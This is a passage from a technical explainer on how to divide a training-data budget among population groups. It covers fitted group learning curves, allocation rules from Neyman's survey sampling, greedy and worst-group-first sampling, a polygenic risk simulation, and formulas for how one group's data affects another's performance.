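In this formula, other groups' data mainly has a level effect. It also has a weak slope effect, because the pooled term flattens as n grows, so each new sample adds less through it. The formula assumes that samples from all other groups count equally and never do harm. Neither assumption always holds. When Rolf and colleagues removed one study from a collection of skin images, the model improved on the remaining images.

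### Fits on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, each with two groups:

- CIFAR-4: small photographs of animals and vehicles, in which the model predicts whether the subject moves by air or land.
- ISIC: skin images from patients aged 55 or over and under 55, which the model classifies as benign or malignant.
- Goodreads: reviews of history and fantasy books, from which the model predicts the star rating.
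- Mooc: records of online students with and without education beyond secondary level, from which the model predicts who earns a certificate.
- Adult: the census task, with women and men as the groups.

They varied both n_g and n to separate their effects. They used 25 splits between the two groups at a fixed total and 99 other combinations of group sizes with different totals. Training on ten random samples for each combination gave 1,240 results per dataset. Before fitting, they dropped results in which the group had too few samples, with a minimum of 50 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. They let each group have its own exponents, between 0 and 2.

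| Dataset and group | Own-data exponent p | Pooled constant τ | Pooled exponent q | Floor δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, animals | 0.47 | about 0 | – | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-4, vehicles | 0.54 | about 0 | – | 0.001 |
| ISIC, 55 or over | 0.20 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| ISIC, under 55 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Goodreads, history | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Goodreads, fantasy | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | about 0 |
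| Mooc, up to secondary | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | about 0 |
| Mooc, beyond secondary | 0.068 | 0.54 | 0.61 | about 0 |
| Adult, women | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | about 0 |
| Adult, men | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

For CIFAR-4, the pooled term is practically zero, so images of planes and cars did little to help the model classify birds and horses. Doubling a group's own images cuts its own-data term by about 30%. For Goodreads, by contrast, doubling the reviews from one genre while keeping the total fixed cuts that genre's own-data term by only 5% for history and 1.4% for fantasy, while doubling the total cuts the pooled term by about 23%. This is presumably because readers praise and criticise both genres in much the same words.

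In the skin images, training on older patients' data seems to improve performance on younger patients, but not the other way round. This may be because 31% of the older patients' images showed malignant lesions, compared with 8% of the younger patients', so the older group supplied most of the examples of cancer.

These broad patterns are more trustworthy than the fitted numbers. For CIFAR-4 animals, the fitted pooled constant is close to zero, but its standard deviation is 1.8 million. For fantasy reviews, the fitted floor is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Comparing that zero with the large floor for history reviews is misleading, because with an exponent of 0.020, the own-data term for fantasy shrinks by only 6% between 2,500 and 50,000 reviews, so it is practically a floor over the range of the experiment. The error on women in Adult has the same problem.

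Exponents with small standard deviations can also be unreliable. For Mooc students without education beyond secondary level, the exponent was 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.006. When Rolf and colleagues removed the demographic features and retuned the model, the exponent rose to 1.0. Some of that change may be real, because the model was different. But the estimates also changed with the minimum group size and the combinations of sizes they included. They caution against basing prescriptions on the exact values and suggest comparing the power law with other formulas.

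Exponents are uncertain even for whole datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students followed the same protocol on 18 datasets, including Adult, and produced 1,648 fitted curves. The median exponent among the good fits was about 0.5. For the same dataset and type of model, the exponent varied between students by about 14%. They all used the same random seed, but they could choose details such as how to handle missing values. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error above the floor takes 4 times as much data. An exponent 14% higher or lower would change that to 3.4 or 5 times, respectively.

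Ding also tried fitting one exponent per model type, shared across all datasets. For five of the six types this barely worsened the fit, although a statistical test still favoured separate exponents. The other parameters can evidently make up for much of the error in an exponent, which is convenient for describing a curve but makes the exponent hard to estimate precisely.

### Groups that do not respond

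In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to fit the same formula to models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They first trained models on a random sample of X-rays, then trained them further on sets of a fixed size in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. According to a straight-line fit, increasing a group's share from 0% to 100% raised its accuracy by 3.4 points when the groups were frontal and side views, but by only 0.4 points when they were men and women.

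To fit the formula, they also varied the total amount of data and followed the procedure of Rolf and colleagues. The values after ± are standard deviations.

| Group | Own-data exponent p | Pooled constant τ | Floor δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.30 ± 0.00 | 3,137 ± 13,746 | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Men | 2.00 ± 0.65 | 3,002 ± 13,853 | 0.35 ± 0.02 |
| Side views | 0.85 ± 0.39 | 1.5 ± 4.7 | 0.0 ± 1.4 |
| Frontal views | 0.26 ± 0.34 | 2.2 ± 8.9 | 0.0 ± 1.6 |

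The exponent for women is meaningless despite its apparent precision, because the fit set σ_g to zero, which removes the own-data term and makes any exponent fit equally well. For men, the exponent reached the highest value allowed. Both curves are nearly flat, so the data determine their floors fairly precisely but not how fast they fall. Performance on the views did change with their share of the training data, but the fit barely constrained their floors. The estimates also changed considerably with small changes in the data or the fitting method.

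Alloula and colleagues think the formula worked better for Rolf and colleagues because all of their groups improved with a larger share. In their own analysis, Alloula and colleagues fitted straight lines, which gave stable estimates of how much a group's share mattered. But a straight line misses any bend in the curve, and the slopes near 0% and 100% were on average about twice as steep as the slope over the whole range. The models had also been trained on X-rays of both sexes before the experiment began. The flat curves for men and women may therefore be the ends of curves that were steeper earlier, so a team training a model from scratch should not assume it can leave one sex out.

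### What an average curve can hide

Most published learning curves show a single average over all the test data, which can hide a group whose error rises. If 95% of the test cases come from a group whose error falls from 20% to 10%, and 5% from a group whose error rises from 20% to 30%, the average error falls from 20% to 11%. The average curve can also have a different shape from the group curves. Novikov proves that exponential curves add up to a power law when their rates follow a gamma distribution (a common family of skewed distributions), so a power law for the population does not imply one for each group.

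Diaz and Madaio argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) that this risk grows with the size of the data. A score depends on who is in the test data, and larger datasets tend to include more communities. Because these communities can want different things from a model, a single measure of quality becomes more likely to misjudge the results for some of them. They cite Birhane and colleagues, who found that as a collection of web images grew, models trained on it became more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals.

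Diaz and Madaio are mainly concerned that groups may need different scores, so reporting the same score separately for each group would solve only part of the problem. Their argument is conceptual, and they fit no curves. In the census results of Chen and colleagues, the choice of score matters even with two fixed groups. The model missed high earners more often among women and wrongly predicted high earnings more often among men. Whether more data would narrow the gap between the groups depended on which of these errors the team counted.

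### Using a fitted curve

A curve can fit well over the measured range and still give a poor estimate of the marginal return, which a team needs to divide a budget. Suppose a group's error is 20% with 400 samples and 12.5% with 6,400. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of 10% passes through both points, and so does one with an exponent of about 0.17 and no floor.

| Samples | Error with a 10% floor | Error with no floor |
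|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1,600 | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| 6,400 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 102,400 | 10.6% | 7.8% |

At 1,600 samples, the curves differ by 0.8 points, less than the standard error of about 1.1 points for a test on 1,000 cases. But at 6,400 samples, the curve without a floor gives a marginal return 70% higher than the other. The team could easily buy its next batch of data for the wrong group, and a forecast for 102,400 samples would be even riskier.

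Fitted curves are safer for estimating a group's error at sizes between those the team has tested, and for checking whether that error is still falling. If the experiment varied n_g and n separately, the curves can also indicate whether a group's error depends mostly on its own data or on everyone's. Rolf and colleagues found that their curves captured these overall trends, even though the parameters were uncertain. But the fitted exponents often differed between groups, and their simple formula for the best allocation assumes that all groups share one exponent.

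If a fitted curve suggests that a small group needs far more than its population share of the data, Rolf and colleagues recommend asking why. The model or its features may suit the larger groups better. If so, improving the model or features could help the small group more than collecting more samples would.

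## Allocation rules when groups do not affect each other

When data from one country does not affect performance in another, for instance because each country has a separate model, the team can work out the best allocation from each country's curve.

### The general rule

Suppose the team wants the highest priority-weighted sum, Σ_g a_g M_g(n_g), that a budget of B can buy. One unit of money buys 1/c_g samples from group g, so it raises the sum by a_g M_g′(n_g) / c_g, where M_g′ is the marginal return from one more sample. At the best allocation this amount is the same for every group. Otherwise the team could do better by moving money from the group where it buys less to the group where it buys more. If λ is the common value, then

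a_g M_g′(n_g) / c_g = λ for every g.

As long as returns diminish in every group, only one allocation meets this condition and spends the whole budget.

Now suppose that the marginal return in every group is b n_g^(−s), so that s sets how quickly returns diminish. Putting this into the condition and solving for n_g gives

n_g = (a_g b / (λ c_g))^(1/s).

Since b and λ are the same for all groups, n_g is proportional to (a_g / c_g)^(1/s). The exponent s is 1/2 for square-root utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and 1 + p for power-law error.

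The table below applies the rule to two groups with equal costs and priorities of 0.8 and 0.2. The last two columns show how much more data a team would need to match the best allocation if it sampled the groups proportionally or equally, assuming the priorities are population shares.

| Curve | s | Best share for the smaller group | Extra data needed with proportional sampling | Extra data needed with equal sampling |
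|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 0.5 | 5.9% | 4.9% | 36% |
| Logarithmic utility | 1 | 20% | none | 21% |
| Power-law error, p = 0.1 | 1.1 | 22.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Power-law error, p = 0.5 | 1.5 | 28.4% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Power-law error, p = 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 11% | 11% |

The larger group has four times the priority, so the team should keep buying samples from it until its marginal return is a quarter of the smaller group's. On a square-root curve, returns diminish slowly, so the larger group should get 16 times as many samples as the smaller group. On a power law with p = 1, it should get twice as many. The faster returns diminish, the closer the best allocation is to equal sampling.

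Proportional sampling gives the smaller group 20%, which is exactly right only for logarithmic curves, unless the groups are the same size, in which case every rule here gives the same answer. It takes too much data from the smaller group if utility follows a square root and too little if error follows a power law. The resulting loss is often small, because many measured exponents for neural networks are near 0.1, and at that value proportional sampling is almost as good as the best allocation. When p = 1, proportional and equal sampling both leave a population error of K b / n above the floor, whatever the population shares, where K is the number of groups and b is here the constant in the power law.

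The effect of price also depends on the curve. Suppose one group's samples become four times as expensive. Under the square-root form, the team should buy a sixteenth as many relative to the other groups, so relative spending on that group falls to a quarter. Under the logarithmic form, it should buy a quarter as many, so relative spending stays the same. Under a power law with p = 1, it should buy half as many, so relative spending doubles. With logarithmic curves, the team can therefore ignore prices and divide its money in proportion to the priorities.

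The rule can also be used in reverse to find the priorities for which an existing dataset would be optimal. With equal costs and p = 0.5, an 80/20 dataset is optimal if the larger group's priority is 4^1.5 = 8 times the smaller group's, which gives the smaller group only 11% of the total weight. Cai and colleagues propose a similar audit, in which an auditor sets their own priorities, estimates the highest utility achievable within the budget, and compares it with the utility of the builder's dataset. A large gap suggests that the builder had different priorities.

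### Minimising population error

Groups can also differ in how much they gain from the same amount of data. If group g has its own constant b_g in the marginal return, the rule becomes n_g proportional to (a_g b_g / c_g)^(1/s). Proposition 2 of Rolf and colleagues is a case of this. They minimise the population error under their formula with own and pooled data,

Σ_g π_g (σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g),

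with the total n fixed. The pooled terms and the floors do not depend on how the team divides the samples, so only Σ_g π_g σ_g² α_g^(−p) remains to minimise. At the minimum, π_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)) is the same for every group, which gives

α_g = (π_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_j (π_j σ_j²)^(1/(p+1)).

The best shares do not depend on the total, the pooled terms or the floors, so a high floor is no reason to buy more data for a group. The team can also use the formula for a single shared model, as long as samples from every group contribute equally to the pooled term. But if the cost per sample differs between groups, the total changes with the shares, and the best shares then depend on the pooled term.

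Rolf and colleagues then show that minimising population error over-represents small groups. If σ_g is the same for all K groups, any group with a population share of 1/K or less should get at least that share of the data. To see why, divide the best share by the population share:

α_g / π_g = π_g^(−p/(p+1)) / Σ_j π_j^(1/(p+1)).

The sum in the denominator is largest when all groups are the same size, where it equals K^(p/(p+1)). The ratio is therefore at least (K π_g)^(−p/(p+1)), which is at least 1 when π_g ≤ 1/K.

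Some groups of above-average size also get more than their population share. Rolf and colleagues give the example of four groups with population shares of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%. With p = 1, the formula gives them 52.4%, 34.8%, 6.4% and 6.4% of the data, so only the largest group gets less.

A small group can merit more than its proportional share of the data even though it barely affects the average, because with so few samples its error is still falling fast. For example, if two groups make up 99% and 1% of the population, with p = 1 and equal constants, moving from proportional sampling to the best allocation raises the small group's share of the data from 1% to 9.1%. The part of the small group's error that data can remove falls by 89%, while the same part of the large group's error rises by 9%.

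A similar problem arises when a team picks a small subset of existing data to train on. *FairCore* (Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the team picks the subset to represent the dataset as a whole, a group's excess error is at least proportional to n / n_g, so this lower bound grows as the group's share of the dataset shrinks. The paper's method also controls how closely the subset approximates each group. In tests on three multilingual benchmarks, keeping 10% of the data, it raised accuracy on the worst-off group by up to 14.2 points over random selection, with no statistically significant loss in average accuracy.

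The result that the smaller group should be over-represented depends on the assumed curve and on the groups having equal constants. Under the square-root form, the best allocation gives the smaller of two otherwise identical groups less than its population share. Under a power law, the smaller group should also get less than its share if it is easy enough to learn. With population shares of 80% and 20% and p = 0.5, this happens when the smaller group's σ² is less than half the larger group's. If its σ² is four times the larger group's, the two groups should get equal amounts of data.

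When the groups' exponents differ, as the fitted ones often did, the formula no longer holds and the best shares change with the budget. Suppose two groups have equal priorities and costs, and their errors above the floor are n^(−0.5) and n^(−0.25). The second group, whose error falls more slowly, should get about 67% of 1,500 samples but 81% of 123,000, because the first group has less error left to remove at the larger budget.

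### The older rule for surveys

Rolf and colleagues trace the study of such allocations back to survey statistics. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, considered how to estimate a population total from a sample divided among strata, which correspond to the groups here. Stratum i contains M_i units, and the quantity of interest has a standard deviation of S_i among them. If the survey samples m_i units from each stratum, the variance of the estimated total is

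Σ_i (M_i S_i)² / m_i − Σ_i M_i S_i².

Only the first sum depends on the sample sizes. Its marginal return falls as m_i^(−2), so s = 2 and the best m_i is proportional to the square root of (M_i S_i)², which is M_i S_i. This allocation takes more units from strata that are large or varied. According to *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1995), the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had published the idea of optimal allocation in 1923, and Neyman did not credit him.

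When unit costs differ between groups, the number of units taken from each group should also be inversely proportional to the square root of its unit cost, as GUS, Poland's statistical office, states in its glossary entry *Neyman allocation*. This again follows from the general rule with s = 2.

The survey rule and the machine learning rule give different allocations even when both errors fall as 1/n, so a team planning training data should not use a survey formula unchanged. With population shares of 80% and 20% and equal spread, Neyman's rule gives the smaller group 20% of the sample, while Proposition 2 with p = 1 gives it 33.3%. A survey combines its group averages into one number, so an estimate that is too high in one group can cancel one that is too low in another. Each group's variance therefore counts in proportion to the square of its population share. A model's mistakes on different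 people do not cancel, so each group's error counts in proportion to the share itself.

Neyman's rule also requires knowing what the survey is for. In a study of Polish workers that sampled small districts, the number of workers per district varied much more in some strata than in others. Neyman thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from a stratum where 60% of people were workers as from one where 5% were. But he warned against dropping the 5% stratum, since it might contain just as many workers in total, with different family conditions.

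The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had a harder problem because they had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep without knowing what future research would study. Neyman pointed out that a wrong adjustment can make an estimate less precise than proportional sampling would, and recommended proportional sampling for such cases.

Small departures from the optimal allocation usually make little difference. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* (2018), which studies compromises between proportional sampling and Neyman's rule, proves that the region around the best compromise is flat. The team can therefore tolerate some error in its estimates of spread, or of σ_g.

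### The greedy rule

The formulas so far require the team to know the curves' shapes in advance. Cai and colleagues propose a greedy rule for buying data in batches that requires estimating only the next step of each curve. The team picks a batch price, h, which buys h / c_g samples from group g. Before each purchase, it estimates for each group how much utility would rise if it spent h on that group. It buys the batch with the largest expected rise, retrains, updates its estimates and repeats until the money runs out.

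The invented figures below show how much each batch from two countries would add to total utility.

| Batch | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 2 |

With money for four batches, the team buys from A, B, A and B, for a total gain of 28. These four batches have the largest gains in the table, so no other choice gives a higher total.

Theorem 1 of Cai and colleagues generalizes this result. It assumes that utility is a priority-weighted sum, that the learning curves are increasing and concave, and that the effect of one more sample from group j on any group's performance depends only on n_j, the amount of data from group j already in the dataset. Under these conditions, a team that starts with no data and knows the value of each next batch will reach the best allocation possible in whole batches.

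1. Add the data one group at a time. By the last assumption, data from group j changes M_k by the same amount however much data the other groups have. So M_k is a constant plus f_k1(n_1) + … + f_kK(n_K), where f_kj is the effect of group j's data on group k.
2. Weight these effects by the priorities and add them up. Utility is then a constant plus F_1(n_1) + … + F_K(n_K), where F_j = Σ_k a_k f_kj is the total value of group j's data.
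3. The value of a particular batch, such as the third batch from group j, is therefore the same whatever the team buys elsewhere. The value of a whole allocation is the sum of the values of its batches.
4. Because the curves are concave, each batch from a group is worth no more than the one before it.
5. The budget buys d = B / h batches, so no allocation can be worth more than the d most valuable batches put together.
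6. At each step, the next batch from each group is the most valuable one left in that group, by step 4. The best of these is the most valuable batch left anywhere. After d purchases the team owns the d most valuable batches, which is the limit in step 5.

The condition that Cai and colleagues describe as an absence of cross-group effects still allows level effects, which are the functions f_kj with j different from k. For example, in M_A = √n_A + 0.2√n_B, the level effect is 0.2√n_B, the contribution of B's data to A's performance. The greedy rule still works because the team includes the benefit to A when it values a batch from B.

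The condition requires ∂²M_k / ∂n_i ∂n_j to be zero whenever i and j differ. This rules out slope effects, where data from one group changes how much an extra sample from another group raises M_k. For example, suppose M_A = √(n_A + 0.3 n_B) and the team has 100 samples from A. One more sample from A raises M_A by about 0.05 when there is no data from B, but by only 0.025 when there are 1,000 samples from B. The value of a batch from A then depends on how much data the team has from B, so step 3 of the proof fails. The greedy rule can still do well when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

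Choosing each batch by its immediate gain can also fail when the curves are not concave. Suppose the first batch from country A added only 1, because the model was still near guessing, and the second added 15. A team using this rule with money for two batches would buy both from B and gain 12, although two from A would have added 16. Real curves can start like this, so it is safer to begin with a pilot sample from each group, large enough to get the model past the near-guessing region. If the curves are concave from there on, the same proof applies to all later purchases.

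Cai and colleagues also suggest using the sum of the logarithms of the M_k as the utility, which favours groups with low performance without penalising improvements in other groups. If each group's performance depends only on its own data, the greedy rule is optimal for this utility too, because the utility is still a sum of separate concave functions. With level effects, the greedy rule is not guaranteed to be optimal, because B's data would change how much a further gain in A's performance adds to the utility.

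### Worst-group-first sampling

A team that cares about its worst-off group can follow a simpler rule. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) proposes taking a new sample from the group on which the current model has the highest loss, updating the model and repeating. The team has to measure each group's current loss but does not need to estimate any slopes.

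If groups do not affect each other, only data from the worst-off group can raise the lowest performance. Worst-group-first sampling is therefore the best way to raise it, to within a batch, as long as each group's performance keeps rising with more of its own data. This holds even without diminishing returns, and differences in the cost of data between groups do not change the order of purchases.

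Abernethy and colleagues study the more complex case of one model shared by all groups. For models with a convex loss, such as linear and logistic regression, they prove that the expected loss on the worst-off group approaches the lowest value any model of that type could achieve. The gap shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of samples, apart from an error from measuring each group's loss on limited data.

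The proof compares the trained model with the fixed model that has the lowest worst-group loss. Every training sample comes from the group that has the highest loss at the time, so the average loss on these samples tracks the average worst-group loss. Gradient descent, which updates the model, keeps this average close to the fixed model's average loss on the same samples. Those samples come from a mixture of groups, and the fixed model's loss on a mixture cannot exceed its loss on its worst group.

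In their experiments on small datasets, the worst-off group's loss fell over time, while the other groups' losses typically rose. The groups affected each other because a single model was fitted to all of them. On a larger dataset of 101,766 hospital records, their method predicted readmission better than ordinary training for the two oldest age groups.

Always sampling the group with the highest measured error can fail when the measurements are inaccurate. If a group happens to look good on a few test samples, the team stops sampling it and may never discover the mistake. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, therefore choose the group whose error could plausibly be highest, given the uncertainty in the measurements. They also sample any group that has fewer than a minimum number of samples. Each time, they draw one sample for training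 and one for measuring error, so half the samples go to measurement. In simulations repeated 100 times, the original rule often settled on the wrong mixture. Their method eventually found the right one, and so did a version of the original rule that sometimes chose a group at random.

A more serious objection is that the rule keeps paying for a group that has almost reached its floor. The two countries with errors of 5 + 200/√n and 15 + 100/√n percent show how expensive this can be. With 10,331 images to divide between them, the results are:

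| Rule | Images from A | Images from B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average of the two errors | 6,338 | 3,993 | 7.5% | 16.6% |
| Worst-group-first | 331 | 10,000 | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Worst-group-first sampling lowers the error in country B by 0.6 points but raises it in A by 8.5 points. Because B's error can never fall below 15%, a team following this rule with a larger budget would keep spending nearly all the extra money there. Cai and colleagues also criticize the rule for ignoring how quickly each group improves.

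A defender of the rule can reply that it serves a different aim. If only the worst-off group counts, a gain of 0.6 points in B justifies any loss in A that leaves A no worse off than B. The table shows how much A loses, and a team that finds the loss too large should choose a different aim. This defense holds only while the worst-off group is still improving. Once its curve is flat, more samples from that group help nobody, and the team could spend the money on other groups without hurting the worst-off group.

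Shekhar and colleagues found such a limit when they trained logistic regression models on the census income data, with four groups defined by sex and by whether people were white. Under every sampling method they tested, the lowest accuracy of any group approached 80.5% as the dataset grew. No allocation could raise the lowest accuracy above that, because 80.5% is the best logistic regression can do for white men, even when it is fitted to them alone. The adaptive methods reached this limit with fewer samples than equal sampling.

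To limit the waste, Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing each sample from the whole population with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the worst-off group. Shekhar and colleagues instead check whether accuracy on each group has been rising and favour the groups where it has. They tested this on artificial data in which accuracy on one group soon levelled off at a low value while accuracy on the other kept improving. The check left accuracy on the worst-off group about the same and raised accuracy on the other group by 4 points. It estimates whether more data still helps, which is part of what the greedy rule uses.

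### A simulation of genetic risk scores

Cai and colleagues compared these rules in a simulation of polygenic risk scores, which combine the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's disease risk. They simulated the genomes of 200,000 people of European ancestry and 200,000 of African ancestry, along with a hypothetical disease that affected 5% of each group. They trained a separate model for each ancestry.

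Performance was the average value per person of using the model to decide whom to treat. Each treatment subtracted 5 units of value and added 100 if the person would otherwise have got the disease, so treatment was worthwhile for people with a risk above 5%. Treating everyone would have had an average value of zero, and using a perfect model would have had an average value of 4.75.

Each training sample was a pair of people, one with the disease and one without. Samples cost the same in both groups. The table gives average performance over 50 simulations.

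| Ancestry | With 500 samples | With 5,000 samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 1.69 | 2.31 | 0.62 |
| European | 0.158 | 0.447 | 0.289 |

The African-ancestry model performed better at every training set size and improved about twice as much with more data. The researchers started with 500 samples from each group and added more in steps of 100, up to a total of 5,000.

To estimate the marginal return for the greedy rule, they fitted a straight line to the last five measurements of each group's performance. Using more measurements would have reduced the noise but given an out-of-date slope, because the curves were flattening. The estimates were still noisy enough that one unlucky measurement could rule a group out. To prevent this, they drew a slope at random from the plausible positive values for each group and bought data from the group with the steeper slope.

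The four strategies gave very different results:

- **Equal sampling** bought 2,500 samples from each group.
- **Proportional sampling** followed the shares of Black and non-Hispanic white people in the US census, and so bought mostly European-ancestry data. Compared with equal sampling, it gave up a substantial gain for people of African ancestry in return for a modest one for people of European ancestry.
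- **Worst-group-first sampling** bought only European-ancestry data, because performance for that group was lower at every size. African-ancestry performance stayed at its starting level, while the last European-ancestry samples added almost nothing.
- **The greedy rule** came close to the best possible allocation over a wide range of priorities, with small losses from noise in the estimated slopes.

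When the researchers set the priorities to the census shares, the greedy rule collected more African-ancestry data than proportional sampling did, which improved both the results for people of African ancestry and the population average. It collected still more when the priorities were equal. Raising the African-ancestry group's priority further, to 1.5 times the other group's, changed little because that group had little left to gain. Cai and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that treating groups equally in sampling does not guarantee equal or equitable outcomes.

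The simulation's settings produced the gap between the two ancestries. To make the disease easier to predict in one group, the researchers ranked genetic variants by how much more common the rarer version was in the African-ancestry population than in the European-ancestry one, and made the top 1,000 the causes of the disease. Many real risk scores work worse for people of African ancestry, who make up about 2% of participants in the studies that supply the data, compared with 78% for people of European ancestry. The simulation therefore tests the allocation rules on a pair of known curves, and with real genetic data the curves and the best allocation could be quite different.

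## How data from one group changes another group's curve

In the genetic simulation, each ancestry had its own model, so data from one group could not affect the other. Teams that train one shared model need a formula for how group B's data changes group A's curve. The three formulas below differ in whether they count samples from different groups equally and whether they allow more data to hurt performance.

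### A pooled term

The simplest formula adds a term for the total amount of data, as in the curve that Rolf and colleagues fitted to five datasets:

R_g = σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

The pooled term affects the best shares only if costs differ, because n then depends on how the team splits its money. One more sample from group g lowers the population error by

p π_g σ_g² n_g^(−(p+1)) + q T n^(−(q+1)), where T = Σ_k π_k τ_k².

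The second part is the same for every group, so a unit of money buys more of it in a cheap group.

Suppose two groups each make up half the population, a sample costs 1 from one group and 4 from the other, and the budget is 1,000. Each group's error above the floor is 1/n_g + 5/n, roughly as in the earlier shared linear model with five features.

| Plan | Cheap samples | Expensive samples | Error, cheap group | Error, expensive group | Average error |
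|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the pooled term | 333 | 167 | 0.0130 | 0.0160 | 0.0145 |
| Includes the pooled term | 554 | 111 | 0.0093 | 0.0165 | 0.0129 |

Including the pooled term moves a third of the expensive group's money to the cheap group. The expensive group's performance drops only slightly because it also benefits from the larger total amount of training data.

The weakness of this formula is that it counts samples from all other groups equally. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier law for language models, in which the loss on one type of text depended only on that type's share of the data and the total amount of data. Some of the other types might be very useful for the task and others useless. A law with a separate term for each type predicted the losses considerably better.

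### An effective sample size

A more flexible formula converts every sample into its equivalent in samples from the group in question. The transfer weight t_kj is the number of samples from group k that one sample from group j is worth for performance on group k. Then

M_k = f(m_k), with m_k = Σ_j t_kj n_j,

where f is an ordinary learning curve and m_k is the effective sample size.

Cai and colleagues apply this formula to a hypothetical deforestation model for four countries, with the square root as the curve f. In three of the countries, an image from the country itself has a weight of 1. In the fourth, where images are less informative, it has a weight of 0.5. An image from any other country has a weight of 0.3. With 200 images from each country, performance in the first three is √(200 + 0.3 × 600) = 19.5, compared with 14.1 from their own images alone. In the fourth it is √(100 + 180)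 = 16.7, and other countries contribute most of the effective sample (180 of 280).

Differentiating once gives the return on a group's own data, and differentiating again gives the effect of group j's data on that return:

∂M_k/∂n_k = t_kk f′(m_k)

∂²M_k/∂n_k∂n_j = t_kk t_kj f″(m_k).

When returns diminish, f″ is negative. If group j's data helps group k, t_kj is positive, so the second expression is negative and **helpful outside data lowers the return on a group's own data**. In the earlier example, M_A = √(n_A + 0.3 n_B), 1,000 samples from B raised A's effective sample from 100 to 400 and halved the return on A's own data. The same increase would cut the return to a quarter under a logarithm and to an eighth under a power law with p = 0.5. B's data both raises M_A and lowers the return on A's own data because it moves A further along its curve.

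Researchers have fitted versions of this formula to real models. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) first fits a power law to each type of scan alone, then replaces the number of scans with the effective number. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) fits, for each type of text, a floor plus a power law of the weighted total, and updates the fit during training. Its weights must add up to 1 and cannot be negative, so the fitted curves cannot show harm from other types of text even if it occurs.

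The weights can differ between the two directions. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) illustrates this with models that split cases at a cutoff. Suppose a plot counts as cleared if its brightness is above a cutoff, which is the same in countries A and B. Plots in A are spread evenly over the brightness scale, but B has few plots near the cutoff. Data from A locates the cutoff precisely enough for both countries. Data from B leaves it uncertain over a wide range of brightness. This causes few mistakes in B, where few plots fall in that range, but many more in A.

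This example also gives reason to doubt that the weights are constant. If the density of B's plots falls linearly to zero at the cutoff, the gap shrinks as 1/√n_B with B's data but as 1/n_A with A's. Ignoring constant factors, 100 samples from B then shrink the gap as much as 10 from A, but 10,000 from B shrink it only as much as 100 from A.

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, derive a similar result for groups with the same inputs and the same correct answers but labels of different reliability. An example is a set of images labelled partly by experts and partly by the public. For the best possible method, the effective sample size for A is

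n_A + n_B^e, with e = (2β + d) / (2γβ + d).

Here d is the number of input features, and β describes how smoothly the probability of each label changes with them. The exponent γ describes how much the signal in B's labels weakens in cases where A's labels are already close to a coin toss. At γ = 1, e is also 1, and each sample from B is worth the same however many there are. With d = 2, β = 1 and γ = 2, e is 2/3, so 1,000 samples from B are worth about 100 from A, and a million are worth about 10,000.

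A sample from group B can also help group A more than a sample from A itself, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. This can happen when B has more cases near the cutoff, or when B's data comes from a controlled laboratory and A's from noisy field conditions. All these results describe how fast error falls only up to constant factors, so they do not provide weights a team could use in a budget.

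Outside data may also change the exponent. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), each type of text adds an amount, positive or negative, to the exponent for a test. If the shares stay fixed, the exponent is the baseline plus the average of these amounts, weighted by share. For example, if the baseline is 0.2, half the text comes from a type that adds 0.1, and the rest adds nothing, the exponent is 0.25. Doubling the data then removes 16% of the reducible loss instead of 13%. In this model, helpful outside data can therefore make a curve steeper, which it cannot do in the effective-sample model.

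### When outside data helps and harms

With either the pooled term or a positive transfer weight, more data never raises a group's predicted error. With a negative weight it does, but the predicted harm begins with the first sample, whereas real effects can change direction as data accumulate.

*Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) defines a negative data externality as a case where adding samples from one or more sources, with the same training procedure, raises the expected error on some group. Because the definition uses expected error, an increase caused by one unlucky batch of data does not count.

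In such a case, the team can also do better with the data it already has. It can train a second model on the smaller allocation, use it only for the harmed group, and keep the original model for everyone else. The harmed group's expected error then falls and the other groups' expected errors stay the same, provided the team knows which group each new example belongs to.

Estimating an average is the simplest case in which the same outside data can help or harm. Suppose a team wants the mean of some quantity in group A but averages all its samples from A and B. Individual values have variance σ² in both groups, and the group means differ by D. The pooled average has variance σ²/(n_A + n_B). A fraction n_B/(n_A + n_B) of the samples comes from B, so the average is off by that fraction of D. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

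error = σ²/(n_A + n_B) + (n_B/(n_A + n_B))² D².

With σ² = 1 and 100 samples from A, the results are:

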